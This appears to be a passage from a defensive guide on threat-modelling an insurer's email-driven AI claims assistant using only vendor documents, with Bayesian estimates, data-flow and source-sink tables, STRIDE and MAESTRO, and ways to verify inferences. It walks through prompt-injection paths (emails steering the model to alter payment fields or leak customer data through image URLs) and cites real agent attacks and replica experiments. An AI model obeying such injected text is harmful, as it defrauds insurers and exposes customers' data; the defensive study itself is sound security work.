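| "as they come in" | Trigger that needs no employee | Implied | What exactly starts it |
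| "as they come in" | Trigger is the arrival of each email | Typical | It may be a frequent schedule instead |
| "and their attachments" | Software that turns files into model input | Implied | Text extraction, or images sent straight to the model |
| "checks them against your policy documents" | Retrieval from a document store | Implied | Customers' insurance contracts, the insurer's internal rules, or both |
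| "drafts replies for your team" | Place where drafts wait for a person | Implied | A drafts folder, or a screen in the claims system |
| Not mentioned | Permission to send email | Guess | Whether the mailbox permission includes sending |
| "updates the claims system" | Write access to claims records | Implied | Which fields, and whether a person approves each change |
| "remembers earlier cases" | Store of earlier cases | Implied | The same customer's cases, or everybody's |
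| Not mentioned | Credentials that work with nobody signed in | Implied | Whose account they belong to |
| Not mentioned | Model from an outside provider | Typical | Which provider |
| Not mentioned | Web application with a staff login | Typical | Whether staff work only in the claims system |
| Not mentioned | Detailed logs of each run | Guess | What they record and for how long |

Only one of the 13 parts is stated. Seven are implied, three are typical and two are guesses. Even the stated part is incomplete, because the vendor did not say whose mailbox the assistant reads.

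Small differences in the vendor's wording change the labels. If the announcement had said only that the assistant "reads claim emails", it could have described an add-in that reads a message when a claims handler opens it, and the trigger's label would have dropped to a guess. The words "as they come in" rule out that design, if the marketing department chose them carefully, but they don't show whether each email starts a run. The label for that row rests partly on Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a beginners' course whose exercise uses a trigger that fires when an email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox. A standard exercise in a popular tool is reasonable evidence of common practice, but this vendor may not use Microsoft's tool.

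The credentials are labelled "implied" because the announcement never mentions them, but they follow from the trigger. An email can arrive at three in the morning, when no claims handler is signed in, and the assistant still has to open the policy documents and write to the claims system, so it needs credentials of its own. If the team later learned that the assistant waits for a handler to open each email, they would remove the labels from both the trigger and the credentials.

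The two most important open questions are what "your policy documents" and "earlier cases" refer to. The policy documents could be customers' insurance contracts, which contain personal details, or the insurer's internal rules for handling claims, which a dishonest claimant would want to read. The earlier cases could be one customer's or everyone's. The assistant would have to draw on everyone's cases for one claimant's email to influence how it handles another's. The table is the starting point for a diagram of the data flows and the likely attacks.

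### Changing a belief when new evidence arrives

The team's most important open question about the trigger is who can start the agent. The product may act on email from any sender, or it may ignore senders who are not registered customers. Insurers regularly hear from strangers, such as the other driver in a car accident, which favors accepting any sender, but vendors also know that an open mailbox attracts fraud and junk. The team assigns a probability of 0.5 that any sender can start the agent.

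It then watches the vendor's demonstration. The presenter sends a claim from an address that she describes as unknown to the insurer, and a draft reply appears a few seconds later. The team needs two numbers to weigh this. One is how likely the scene would be if any sender could start the agent, which it puts at 0.9, because a spam filter might still have stopped the message. The other is how likely it would be if only registered senders could. The team puts that at 0.2, because the presenter might have registered the address beforehand or switched the check off for the recording. All the numbers here are illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

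0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The calculation is easier to reuse with odds. A belief of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The scene is 4.5 times as likely if any sender can start the agent (0.9 divided by 0.2), so the odds become 4.5 to 1, which is again about 0.82. The result depends on numbers the team estimated by judgement. If demonstrators register addresses in advance so often that the 0.2 should be 0.4, the belief rises only to about 0.69. Writing the numbers down lets colleagues argue about a particular estimate, which is easier than arguing about whether the video was "convincing".

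The video shows only that the demonstration account handled an email from a supposed stranger. Under the team's definitions, it is still a guess that the insurer's own installation will do the same, and that guess is now marked 0.82.

Suppose the team next finds a launch post promising that the assistant "handles every claim, whoever sends it", and a customer success story in which "even first-time claimants get an answer the same day". Multiplying the odds by 4.5 for each of them is valid only if the sources are independent, meaning that each would be just as likely to appear whatever the others contained. If they were, three such pieces of evidence would bring the odds to about 91 to 1, a belief of almost 0.99.

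Marketing claims almost never meet that condition. The same department probably wrote the post and the video script from one brief and approved the success story before publication. If the brief is wrong about who can send claims, all three repeat the mistake. The weight of the second source depends on how much more likely the vendor would be to publish it if the claim were true than if it were false, given that the video already exists. A vendor willing to stage the scene would be nearly as willing to write the sentence even if the claim were false, so the ratio is close to 1 and the belief should stay near 0.82.

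The same dependence affects inferences about different parts of the product. All seven implied entries in the insurer's table rest on a single announcement, so they could all be wrong if the vendor wrote it about a version that has not shipped. Counting the components the team has "found" would therefore be falsely reassuring.

Evidence from people with a different purpose moves the belief further, in either direction. Suppose the administrator manual has a page on limiting the assistant to registered customers. The team might expect such a page with a likelihood of 0.2 if any sender can start the agent, and 0.6 if not. Finding the page lowers the odds that any sender can start the agent from 4.5:1 to 1.5:1, so the belief falls from 0.82 to 0.6. The manual's writer also works for the vendor, so the source is not fully independent, but an administrator who follows a wrong instruction will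 complain, and nobody complains in the same way about a video. If the page also gives the setting's default, that sentence is stronger evidence than ten more launch posts.

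## Drawing the data flows and finding the likely attack paths

The insurer's security team now has 13 parts, each with a confidence label. To see how an email from a stranger could end up changing a payment, the team draws the parts as a data flow diagram, following data from where it enters the system to where it leaves.

### The insurer's diagram in words

1. A sender outside the insurer emails the claims mailbox.
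2. The email starts the assistant, and software turns the message and its attachments into text or images.
3. The assistant fetches policy documents and earlier cases that seem relevant.
4. It joins all of this to the vendor's standing instructions and passes the result to the model, which probably runs at an outside provider.
5. The model returns a draft reply, which waits for a claims handler to send it.
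6. The model also returns changes to the claim, and the assistant writes them to the claims system with its own credentials.
7. The assistant saves the case for later use, and perhaps a trace of the run in a log.

Trust boundaries lie between the sender and the mailbox, between the insurer's systems and the vendor's service, and between the vendor and the model provider. There is another within step 4, which combines a stranger's words with the vendor's instructions in one text.

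Each arrow takes the weaker of the labels at its two ends. The arrow to the outside provider is therefore "typical", because the provider is labelled "typical". The team also draws an arrow, labelled "guess", for email that the assistant sends without a handler.

### Who can write and who can receive

Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, his talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, turns such a diagram into a matrix. Along one side are the sources, which supply the model's input, and along the other the sinks, which consume its output. The analyst looks for anyone who can put text into a source that leads to a sink they want to reach. For the insurer, the sources are these:

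| Input to the model | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Email text | Any sender, or only registered customers |
| Attachments | The sender, and whoever made the document, such as a garage or a doctor |
| Policy documents | The insurer's staff, and customers too if the documents are contracts containing details they typed in |
| Earlier cases | Everyone who has ever sent a claim, if the store keeps their words |
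| Standing instructions | The vendor, and perhaps the insurer's administrator |

The outputs need the same treatment:

| Output | Who can receive it |
|---|---|
| Draft reply | The claims handler, then the claimant |
| Picture or link inside the draft | Whoever runs the address that the handler's browser contacts |
| Change to the claim | Handlers, payment software and anyone else who reads the claims system |
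| Saved case | The model, when it handles later claims |
| Input sent to the provider | The model provider |
| Log | The vendor's support staff and the insurer's administrators |
| Email sent without a handler (guess) | Any address |

As the attachments row shows, limiting the assistant to registered customers would not be enough, because an honest customer can forward a repair estimate that somebody else has tampered with.

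In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce that combined two such entries, a public web form and a picture, as Willison recounts. Neither would have looked alarming alone. A stranger filled in the form, which created a sales lead. When an employee asked the AI about that lead, text in the form made the model put other leads' email addresses into the picture's URL. Salesforce allowed pictures only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers had registered it.

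### The least trusted input

To decide which combinations are dangerous, Brauchler applies a simple rule: a model deserves exactly as much trust as the least trusted input it has received. The same model can therefore be trustworthy in one run and not in the next. In his example, a user asks a shopping assistant about the weather, and the weather service's answer includes an instruction to buy something. The model has a purchasing tool available, but once the answer arrives, the trust it deserves drops from the user's level to the weather service's.

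Processing untrusted text doesn't make it trustworthy. Brauchler treats it as polluted even after software has turned it into structured data or a second model has checked it.

Every run of the insurer's assistant begins with an email from outside, so the model never deserves more trust than the sender. Letting it update the claims system therefore amounts to letting the sender do so. The saved case also deserves no more trust than the sender, and neither does any later claim that draws on it. The team can reach these conclusions without knowing which model the vendor uses or how it filters input.

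The rule describes a worst case and gives no probability. Like the rule of thumb that David C passes on, it would exclude nearly every product that reads email and acts on it. Brauchler's answer is to have a model with no privileges read the stranger's text and pass only values of a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list, to a model that can act. The insurer's vendor could pass on a policy number, a date and an amount this way. A false amount would still get through, as it would on a paper form, but an instruction to approve the claim would not. The announcement doesn't show whether the vendor splits the work like this, so the team asks the vendor whether the model that reads the email can also call the tool that updates claims.

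### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, the agent follows them to collect private data, and the outside channel delivers that data to the attacker. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. GitHub's official connector for AI agents had all three in one tool. It could open private code repositories, read public issues that anyone can file, and create pull requests that exposed what it had found in the private repositories.

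The insurer's assistant clearly has access to private data (policy documents and earlier cases) and untrusted content (emails). The outside channel is less certain because the assistant is only supposed to draft replies. However, Willison counts any web request as a channel, including one that loads a picture. In May 2026 he reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could display pictures from outside addresses, so opening one could leak download links for the user's files. The insurer's draft screen may also load outside pictures and leak data this way.

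The handler's approval of each draft is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent refused it. Those testers were software developers rather than claims handlers, and Anthropic used the result to promote its own automatic alternative. Still, the team would be unwise to rule out an attack path because a person has to approve a step in it.

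Willison considers the outside channel the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by restricting outbound requests, but malicious text can still distort the answers.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A claimant who wants a larger payout doesn't need to move data anywhere, so the team finds that path with Brauchler's rule instead. Neither rule covers an assistant that makes a damaging mistake without an attacker. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent cancels the paid ones too.

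Both rules are based on the assumption that the model will eventually follow the wrong text, and Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt it. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models in its automatic mode. Willison would like independent confirmation, and describes an attack through a malicious software package that he doubts any such mode could stop. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and real attackers choose their attempts instead of drawing them from a test set. The insurer's vendor may use a different model with none of these protections. The team therefore follows OWASP's advice and draws its attack paths as if the injection will work.

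### STRIDE and MAESTRO on the same part of the diagram

Security teams also use checklists to find threats they hadn't already thought of. The best known is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. The team applies STRIDE to step 1, where an email arrives, step 4, where the model reads the email, and step 6, where the assistant updates the claim.

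| STRIDE category | Threat to the insurer |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (false identity) | A sender forges a customer's address, and the assistant files the email under that customer's claim |
| Tampering | Text in the email makes the model change the amount or status of a claim |
| Repudiation (deniable actions) | The claims system shows only the assistant's account, so nobody can prove whose email caused a change |
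| Information disclosure | The model copies another customer's details into the claim |
| Denial of service | A flood of long attachments delays real claims and runs up the bill |
| Elevation of privilege | A sender who may only submit claims gains the assistant's power to edit them |

MAESTRO, a newer checklist built for AI agents, divides an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each, along with threats that cross layers (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Cloud Security Alliance). The same three steps look different with MAESTRO.

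| MAESTRO layer | Threat to the insurer | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model obeys instructions hidden in the email | Model certain, provider typical |
| 2. Data operations | A false case saved today misleads the model about later claims | Store implied |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A compromised software library alters what the assistant writes | None |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder on the vendor's servers steals the assistant's credentials | Credentials implied, servers unknown |
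| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs expose claimants' medical details | Logs are a guess |
| 6. Security and compliance | The assistant's account can change more than its job requires | Permissions unknown |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | A sender turns the agent's goal from assessing a claim to approving it | Email stated, write access implied |

Four of the six STRIDE threats need only parts that the team has labelled "stated" or "implied". The other two are repudiation, which depends on the logs, and information disclosure, which depends on whose cases the store holds. STRIDE suits an inferred diagram because it needs only parts and arrows, but the team will find no threats to a part it forgot to draw. MAESTRO's layers prompt the team to consider libraries, servers and monitoring that no document mentions, but the resulting threats would be much the same for any hosted product. They are mainly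 useful to an outsider as questions for the vendor.

Huang criticises STRIDE for leaving out poisoned data and the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents. A team could classify the saved case as tampering, for example, but nothing in STRIDE would prompt them to consider that an email could cause harm in someone else's claim the following month.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, suggests testing whether STRIDE is enough by imagining an ordinary program in the agent's place and seeing if the threats change. If a simple script copied form fields into the claims system, text in an email could not persuade it to approve anything, so the insurer needs more than STRIDE alone. Bishop Fox recommends using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, though it sells threat modelling and so has a commercial interest in that advice. Its own worked example puts excessive permissions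 under layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another, so a team shouldn't spend long deciding which layer a threat belongs to.

### Recording assumptions about other people's parts

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), starts instead with assets, meaning anything valuable enough to need protection. It considers how much control an attacker could gain over each one, and replaces the usual "can read" and "can write" with nine finer grades. One grade, "contribute", means adding to something without being able to read it, which describes prompt injection well. The insurer's claimant can contribute to the model's input without seeing the rest of it. If the store of earlier cases keeps the wording of emails, the claimant can contribute to that as well.

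For parts that somebody else built, the researchers have the defender write down and justify how much control the defender assumes an attacker has. The justification can be the producer's reputation, records of where the part came from, or the amount of outside research on it. The insurer's team, for example, might assume that no claimant can alter the model itself, because a large company trained it and keeps it on its own servers.

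The team then compares these assumptions with a list of known attacks and the minimum control an attacker needs for each. For a backdoor attack, in which a hidden pattern makes a model misbehave, the attacker must be able to add to the training data and later place the pattern in the input. The claimant can place the pattern in the input, but can add to the training data only if the vendor trains on customers' emails. Neither checklist had covered this point as directly.

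These records complement the confidence labels, but the Intel method was made for developers who know their own part of the system, while an insurer would have to record assumptions about nearly all of it. The method also excludes attacks that an assumption rules out. An outside team following Magpie's rule would keep such an attack on the list but rank it lower, with the assumption noted beside it. The researchers illustrate the method on two example systems but don't compare it with other methods on the same system.

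### A threat model written from API documents

Huang (2025) published *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework* on 24 March 2025, soon after OpenAI released the API, an interface for building agents. It was an early use of MAESTRO on someone else's product. Huang assigned the API's documented parameters to MAESTRO's seven layers, then listed threats, ratings and defences for each layer. He calls the analysis a theoretical exercise, and he ran no tests.

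Leaving aside combinations between layers, the analysis contains 32 threats. A rough way to separate the specific ones is to imagine OpenAI removing a documented feature and see whether the threat goes away. By that test, seven depend on the documents:

- Four concern the stored files that an agent can search, which an attacker could poison, steal or block, or which could simply be out of date.
- Two concern tools that the model calls wrongly or should not be able to call.
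- One concerns `previous_response_id`, a parameter that lets a developer continue an earlier conversation by giving its identifier. An attacker who guessed a valid identifier might enter somebody else's conversation.

The other 25 threats would apply to almost any hosted model. They include poisoned training data, attacks that overload OpenAI's servers, a power cut at a data centre and colluding agents. Prompt injection is also in this group, so a generic threat can still be the most important one. The threat most specific to the product, the guessed identifier, has the only "Low" rating in the analysis.

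Huang marks many defences as primarily OpenAI's responsibility, which may be the more useful feature of his list for a buyer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google's approach to AI Agents* treats a security paper that Google published in 2025 as a published threat model, which buyers can use to judge a vendor's decisions and work out which controls they must add themselves. In the post's view, the paper could be clearer about which controls are the customer's job. If the insurer's vendor has published anything similar, the team can start from it and mark each control as the vendor's, the insurer's or nobody's.

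### Ranking the paths

The team now has more threats than it can investigate. Catalogues publish severity scores, but a threat's severity depends on the deployment. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates the threat of wasting a system's tokens higher in one scenario than in its general table, because the attacker in that scenario needs no privileges. The flood of attachments is likewise a more severe threat to the insurer because anyone can email its mailbox.

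The team therefore makes its own estimates for the two paths that worry it most. As before, all the numbers are illustrative.

On the leak path, a dishonest customer's email makes the model put other customers' details into the address of a picture in the draft. The injection itself counts as certain, which leaves three inferred links. The store must hold every customer's cases, the assistant must use other people's cases when it handles a claim, and the draft screen must load pictures from outside. The team puts each link at 0.8. If they are independent, the path exists with a probability of

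0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Although the team is fairly confident in each of the three inferences, the path depends on all of them and is only slightly more likely than not to exist. For a stranger, the probability falls to about 0.31, because the team puts the chance that any sender can start the agent at 0.6.

The links are probably not independent. The first two both come from the same sentence in the announcement, about remembering earlier cases and using them as context. If they are true or false together, the probability rises to 0.64. If we know nothing about how the three links are related, it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

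On the false-payment path, the email makes the assistant change a field that affects how much the insurer pays. This path depends only on whether the assistant can write to such a field, and the team puts that probability at 0.5. If an open leak path would cost the insurer £200,000 a year on average and an open false-payment path £240,000, the expected annual losses are about £102,000 and £120,000, so false payment ranks first. But if the two linked inferences about earlier cases are either both true or both false, the expected loss from the leak rises to £128,000 and the order reverses. The ranking is too close to be the sole basis for a decision.

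Van hamme and colleagues combine their estimates differently. Where an attacker has several ways to achieve one objective, they count the easiest. Where the attacker must achieve several objectives, they count the hardest. They admit that counting only the easiest way may understate the risk when several moderate paths exist. For example, if two independent ways out each have a 0.5 probability of existing, the chance that at least one exists is 0.75, but their rule gives 0.5. Their rule overstates the risk for a chain of uncertain links. Three independent links that each hold with probability 0.8 all hold with probability of about 0.51, but counting only the weakest gives 0.8.

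Their main case is close to the insurer's. A developer uses the agent OpenClaw to answer customer emails, and a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' records. The researchers rated the risk 9 out of 9. Cutting off network access from the agent's sandbox (its isolated workspace) left the rating at 9, because the tool that sends messages ran outside the sandbox and the developer's chat app loaded pictures automatically. Restricting email recipients and removing web addresses from the agent's answers lowered it to 3. These are expert ratings of a design the researchers could see in full, not test results, but they suggest that the insurer should ask separately about each way data could leave the system.

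Which question to ask first depends on what the answer would change. Suppose that turning off the memory of earlier cases would close the leak path and cost the insurer £60,000 a year in handlers' time, and that withdrawing write access would close the false-payment path and cost £40,000. Each measure costs less than the losses expected from the path it closes, so without more information the insurer would take both. A bad answer from the vendor wouldn't change that decision, but a reassuring one would let the insurer keep the feature. The value of asking a question is the chance of a reassuring answer multiplied by the money that answer would save.

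| Question for the vendor | Chance of a reassuring answer | Saving | Value of asking | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant change any field that affects payment? | 0.5 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £500 |
| Does the draft screen load pictures from outside addresses? | 0.2 | £60,000 | £12,000 | £500 |
| Does the store hold every customer's cases? | 0.2 | £60,000 | £12,000 | £5,000 |
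| Which company supplies the model? | Not applicable | £0 | £0 | £500 |

The question about the store takes more work to answer because this vendor will discuss its storage only under a confidentiality agreement, which involves lawyers. The team asks about pictures first because a reassuring answer may make the agreement unnecessary. Knowing who provides the model would not change either decision here, though it might matter for another reason, such as a rule about where customer data may go.

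### Threat models drafted by language models

Measurements published in 2026 suggest that language models should not do this work unsupervised, even though much of it consists of matching a description against lists. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight models assign threats to 5G mobile networks to STRIDE categories, in 52 configurations that varied the prompts and settings. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Some outputs were not valid answers.

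*SMSI* (2026) automates a longer chain, from a system's design to a ranked list of security controls. One step matches known software vulnerabilities to the attack techniques they make possible. A general language model's first choice was correct 51.8 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for models that match texts by similarity. *SMSI* tested the whole chain on only one system, with nine components and 199 known vulnerabilities, and started from a formal design model, which an outside team doesn't have.

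A complete draft is harder to judge than a single step because it has no answer key. According to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), researchers have usually compared drafts with the work of human experts. The paper explores using applications with deliberately planted flaws instead, which is common for tools that scan code but little studied for tools that analyse designs.

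None of these studies started from a vendor's announcement. A model that drafts from one has to infer the components as well as the threats, and it can easily present a component that is typical of such products as one the announcement mentioned. The insurer's team can still use a draft to lengthen its list if someone traces each suggested component back to the evidence log before adding it to the diagram.

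## Checking the inferences with permission

The insurer's team now has a diagram, two attack paths and a list of questions, all drawn from public documents. It can check them in five ways, listed here from least to most intrusive: reading more, asking the vendor, using the insurer's own account, building a replica, and testing the live product with the vendor's permission. The table applies each one to the team's most valuable question, which is whether the assistant can change a field that affects payment.

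| Check | What it could show | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| More reading | The permissions that the manual tells administrators to grant | Whether this edition uses all of them |
| Question to the vendor | A written list of the fields the assistant can change | Whether the list is right, and stays right after an update |
| The insurer's own account | What the assistant changes when it handles invented claims | What it would change if an email misled the model |
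| Replica | Whether an email can steer an agent of this design into changing such a field | Whether the vendor's product has this design |
| Authorised test | Whether an email can do it in the live product | Attacks nobody tried, and later versions |

Testing a replica comes after ordinary use because the team attacks the replica, although it sends nothing to the vendor's product. The team works down the table and stops when resolving the remaining doubt would not change a decision.

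### Where reading ends and testing begins

Reading means opening material published for people in the team's position, while testing begins when the team sends input to a system to see how it reacts. Signing up for a trial to read a manual behind a login is still reading, although the team accepts the vendor's terms by signing up. Trying unlisted web addresses in the hope of finding an administrator's page is testing, even though it takes only a browser.

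Testing through the insurer's own account is harder to classify. Sending the assistant an invented claim and reading the draft reply is ordinary use, because the insurer pays for that service. Wording the claim to mislead the model makes it a security test. The two kinds of email may differ by only one sentence, so the team should write down the purpose of each email before sending it.

Further reading is more useful at this stage than at the start because the team knows what to look for. For example, someone who has drawn an arrow from the model to the handler's screen can search the manual for its rules on outside pictures, which would have seemed irrelevant a week earlier.

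### Asking the vendor

Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, a guide from the audit firm Hacken, lists what testers need from a client before they begin, including data flow diagrams, outside providers, each tool with its permissions, the rules for human approval, and the limits on memory and outgoing connections. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same things, though most vendors will refuse a few, such as the full system prompt.

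Questions work better when the answer can be checked. A vendor can simply say yes to "Is the assistant protected against prompt injection?", so it is better to ask which fields the assistant's account can write to and which system enforces that limit. A reply that the standing instructions tell the model to leave payments alone is not reassuring. Ajayi warns testers not to present instructions to a model as a substitute for access control.

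A written answer raises an inference to "stated", but it can still be wrong. By the team's earlier estimates, if the vendor's reassurance is false with probability *q*, keeping the feature has an expected cost of *q* × £240,000 a year. Withdrawing write access costs £40,000, so keeping the feature costs less only if *q* is below one in six. A team that thinks *q* is higher than that should withdraw write access whatever the vendor replies.

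If the team puts *q* at 0.05, keeping the feature is the better choice, with an expected loss of £12,000 a year. A further check that reliably exposed a false answer would cut the insurer's cost in those cases from £240,000 to £40,000, so it would be worth 0.05 × £200,000, or £10,000 a year. A few days' work in the insurer's own account would probably cost less.

### Using the insurer's own account

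The insurer controls the mailbox and the claims system, so their logs are evidence independent of the vendor's description of its product. The mail log shows which account opened each message and when. If the team sends ten invented claims at irregular times and the assistant opens each within seconds, arriving email almost certainly triggers it. If the assistant opens them all on the quarter hour, it runs on a schedule. The claims system's log shows which fields the assistant's account changed.

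To test whether the draft screen loads outside pictures, a handler can put one in a draft by hand, using a picture on the insurer's own web server. The server's log then shows whether the handler's browser fetched it. A fetched picture shows that the screen allows the leak, but the vendor may still filter the model's output before it reaches the screen.

To test whether customers share the store of earlier cases, the team invents two customers. It gives the first one's accident an unusual detail, such as a canoe on the car's roof, and then sends a similar claim from the second. If the canoe turns up in the second customer's draft, the store is shared. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, because retrieval may have picked other cases. Even after twenty attempts without a canoe, the true rate at which it appears could still be about 14 per cent.

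These checks belong in a test installation with invented data, because a fake insurance claim in the live system could lead to a real payment. Checking whether the vendor keeps one insurer's cases separate from another's requires two accounts and the vendor's agreement.

### Asking the assistant about itself

A quicker method is to ask the product what it can do. In 2026 Akamai, which sells web security, measured how often this gets an answer. Its researchers asked AI assistants simple questions, without trying to trick them, on more than 170 websites chosen from a list of the 500,000 most popular. They included only assistants from specialist chatbot vendors, assuming these would be better protected than ones the site owners had built themselves.

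| Subject of the question | Answered | Of those, said yes | Said yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | – | – |
| What it may not do | 40% | – | – |
| Searching documents | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Taking in content from other systems automatically | 56% | 37% | about 21% |
| Using tools | 45% | 24% | about 11% |
| Access to confidential data | 73% | 0% | 0% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and for tools the result is much lower than 45 per cent. Even if Akamai had put the question about tools to all 170 assistants, only about 18 would have said that they had them. Akamai asked some questions of smaller groups, whose sizes it doesn't give, so the rows are not strictly comparable. "Answered" may also not mean the same thing in each row. Many of the answers on tools were not a yes, but every answer on document search was, which suggests that Akamai may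 have counted a "no" as a failure to answer.

The row on confidential data shows how much to trust the other rows. No assistant said it had any, but when the researchers examined some assistants' instructions, limits and tools by hand, they concluded that a few must have sensitive information to do the jobs they described. If assistants with and without confidential data all deny having it, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the team's belief.

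A "yes" is better evidence but not proof, because a model can describe a tool that the vendor's instructions mention but the customer has switched off, or make up a plausible one. The team should record the model's exact words and look for a manual page or log entry that confirms them, but should not raise the label to "stated" because of the answer alone.

Akamai calls its figures a lower bound, because a patient attacker would ask better questions over a longer conversation. Assistants would probably disclose more to such an attacker, but some of what they disclose will be false. Akamai also sells a firewall designed to detect this kind of questioning, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The study matters less for the insurer than for a shop with a public chat window, because a stranger who emails a claim to the insurer sees only the reply that a handler approves.

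Akamai's researchers were testing other people's live systems, because they sent input to study the reaction, even though their questions were mild and a public chat window is meant for questions. Akamai does not report asking the websites' owners for permission. The insurer can ask the same questions in its own account.

### Building a replica

A replica lets the team attack the inferred design without touching the vendor's product. The security firm Zenity, for instance, worked from a promotional video to rebuild an agent made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. For the insurer the work goes roughly like this:

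1. Choose one attack path, such as the false payment, and list the parts it passes through.
2. Build those parts on a common agent platform, in the team's own account, with invented customers and claims.
3. Replace any tool that could do harm with one that records the request and does nothing else.
4. Where the design is uncertain, build the rivals too. One version might let the model write to the claims system, while another has ordinary software check and file its output.
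5. Run ordinary claims first, so that the team knows how often the replica makes mistakes without an attacker.
6. Run the attack many times on each version, changing one setting at a time and recording the version of every part.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one surprising answer isn't necessarily a reproducible flaw. Ajayi therefore has testers report how many times they ran a test and how many runs succeeded.

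Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how building a small agent can reveal security flaws. Tenable, a security company, used Copilot Studio to build a travel agent that could create, read and change reservations, and filled it with invented names and card numbers. It was not a copy of any particular company's product. To keep customers from seeing each other's reservations, Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and a tool that looked up one reservation at a time. When the researchers asked for several reservations by number, the agent used the tool repeatedly and returned other people's card details in one message. The agent also had a tool for editing bookings so that customers could change their dates. That tool could also change prices, and the researchers used it to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

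Both failures give the insurer something specific to ask about. A tool that fetches a single record doesn't limit how many records the model can collect, because the model can call it again. The tool itself has to enforce the limit by checking who is asking. Permission to update a claim may well include changing the amount unless somebody has restricted it field by field.

But Tenable chose the weaknesses it found. It built an agent that would fetch any reservation for anyone who gave a number, and a real travel company might have tied each lookup to the customer's login. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems. Its experiment shows that a builder can easily make these mistakes with an ordinary tool, but not how many builders do.

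No replica can show the original's system prompt, filters, permissions or model version, or which options an administrator has changed. Suppose the leak attack works in 12 of 20 runs on the insurer's replica. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can send three emails would succeed at least once with a probability of about 94 per cent, so the team was right to treat the injection as nearly certain. The estimated probability that the path exists at all stays at 0.51, because it depends on the vendor's store and draft screen, and the team chose the ones in the replica.

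A failed attack on the replica is weak evidence too, because the vendor's protections may be worse than the platform's defaults. Under the rule the team took from Magpie, they can lower the threat's rank after a failed attack but can't delete the threat. The replica also won't contain flaws in parts the team didn't know about. For example, the 2026 breach of Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, went through ordinary software that no announcement would have described.

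### Identifying the model from outside

Anyone building a replica has to choose a model, and the vendor may not have said which one it uses. Researchers can estimate some properties of a hidden model from its responses. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model uses to represent the text at each step), the number of layers, and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

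The method relies on the model's last step, which turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the hidden dimension, is far smaller than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. If a researcher tabulates scores for the same tokens across many prompts, the number of independent patterns in the table can't exceed the hidden dimension, and with enough data it reveals that dimension.

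Earlier attacks on the same bottleneck needed controls that most commercial providers have since restricted. Ellis and colleagues use only the probability of each token the model produces. They sample the same prompts repeatedly until enough of the same tokens have appeared under every prompt. They then estimate the number of layers and parameters partly from how long the model takes to begin its answer.

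On 32 open models, whose true dimensions are public, the estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. For models with more than three billion parameters, the estimates of layers and parameters were off by about 53 per cent, even when the researchers had the hidden dimension right. With an error of that size, the estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters would be about 33 or 107 billion. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for models of this size, which would cost more than $200,000 if a million tokens cost one dollar.

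The insurer could not use the method on the assistant anyway. It needs token probabilities, which a draft reply doesn't contain, and the assistant's response time includes fetching documents. Ellis and colleagues describe another method that needs only text. It estimates a model's size from how many obscure factual questions the model answers correctly, on the principle that storing more facts takes more parameters. In a finished product, retrieval could supply some of the answers and distort the estimate.

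Model size matters little to a buyer, and neither of the insurer's attack paths depends on it. The subprocessor list is an easier way to find the provider's name, and a size estimate with a 53 per cent error can't identify the exact version. These methods mostly concern model developers who want to keep their designs secret, though a cheaper form might one day help a customer check that a vendor hasn't quietly switched to a smaller model.

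### Testing the live product

An authorised test is the only check that shows what an attacker could do to the product itself. The insurer can authorise tests of its own mailbox and claims system, but the assistant runs on the vendor's servers and probably sends data to a model provider. The vendor therefore has to agree in writing, and one of them has to find out what the hosting company and the model provider allow.

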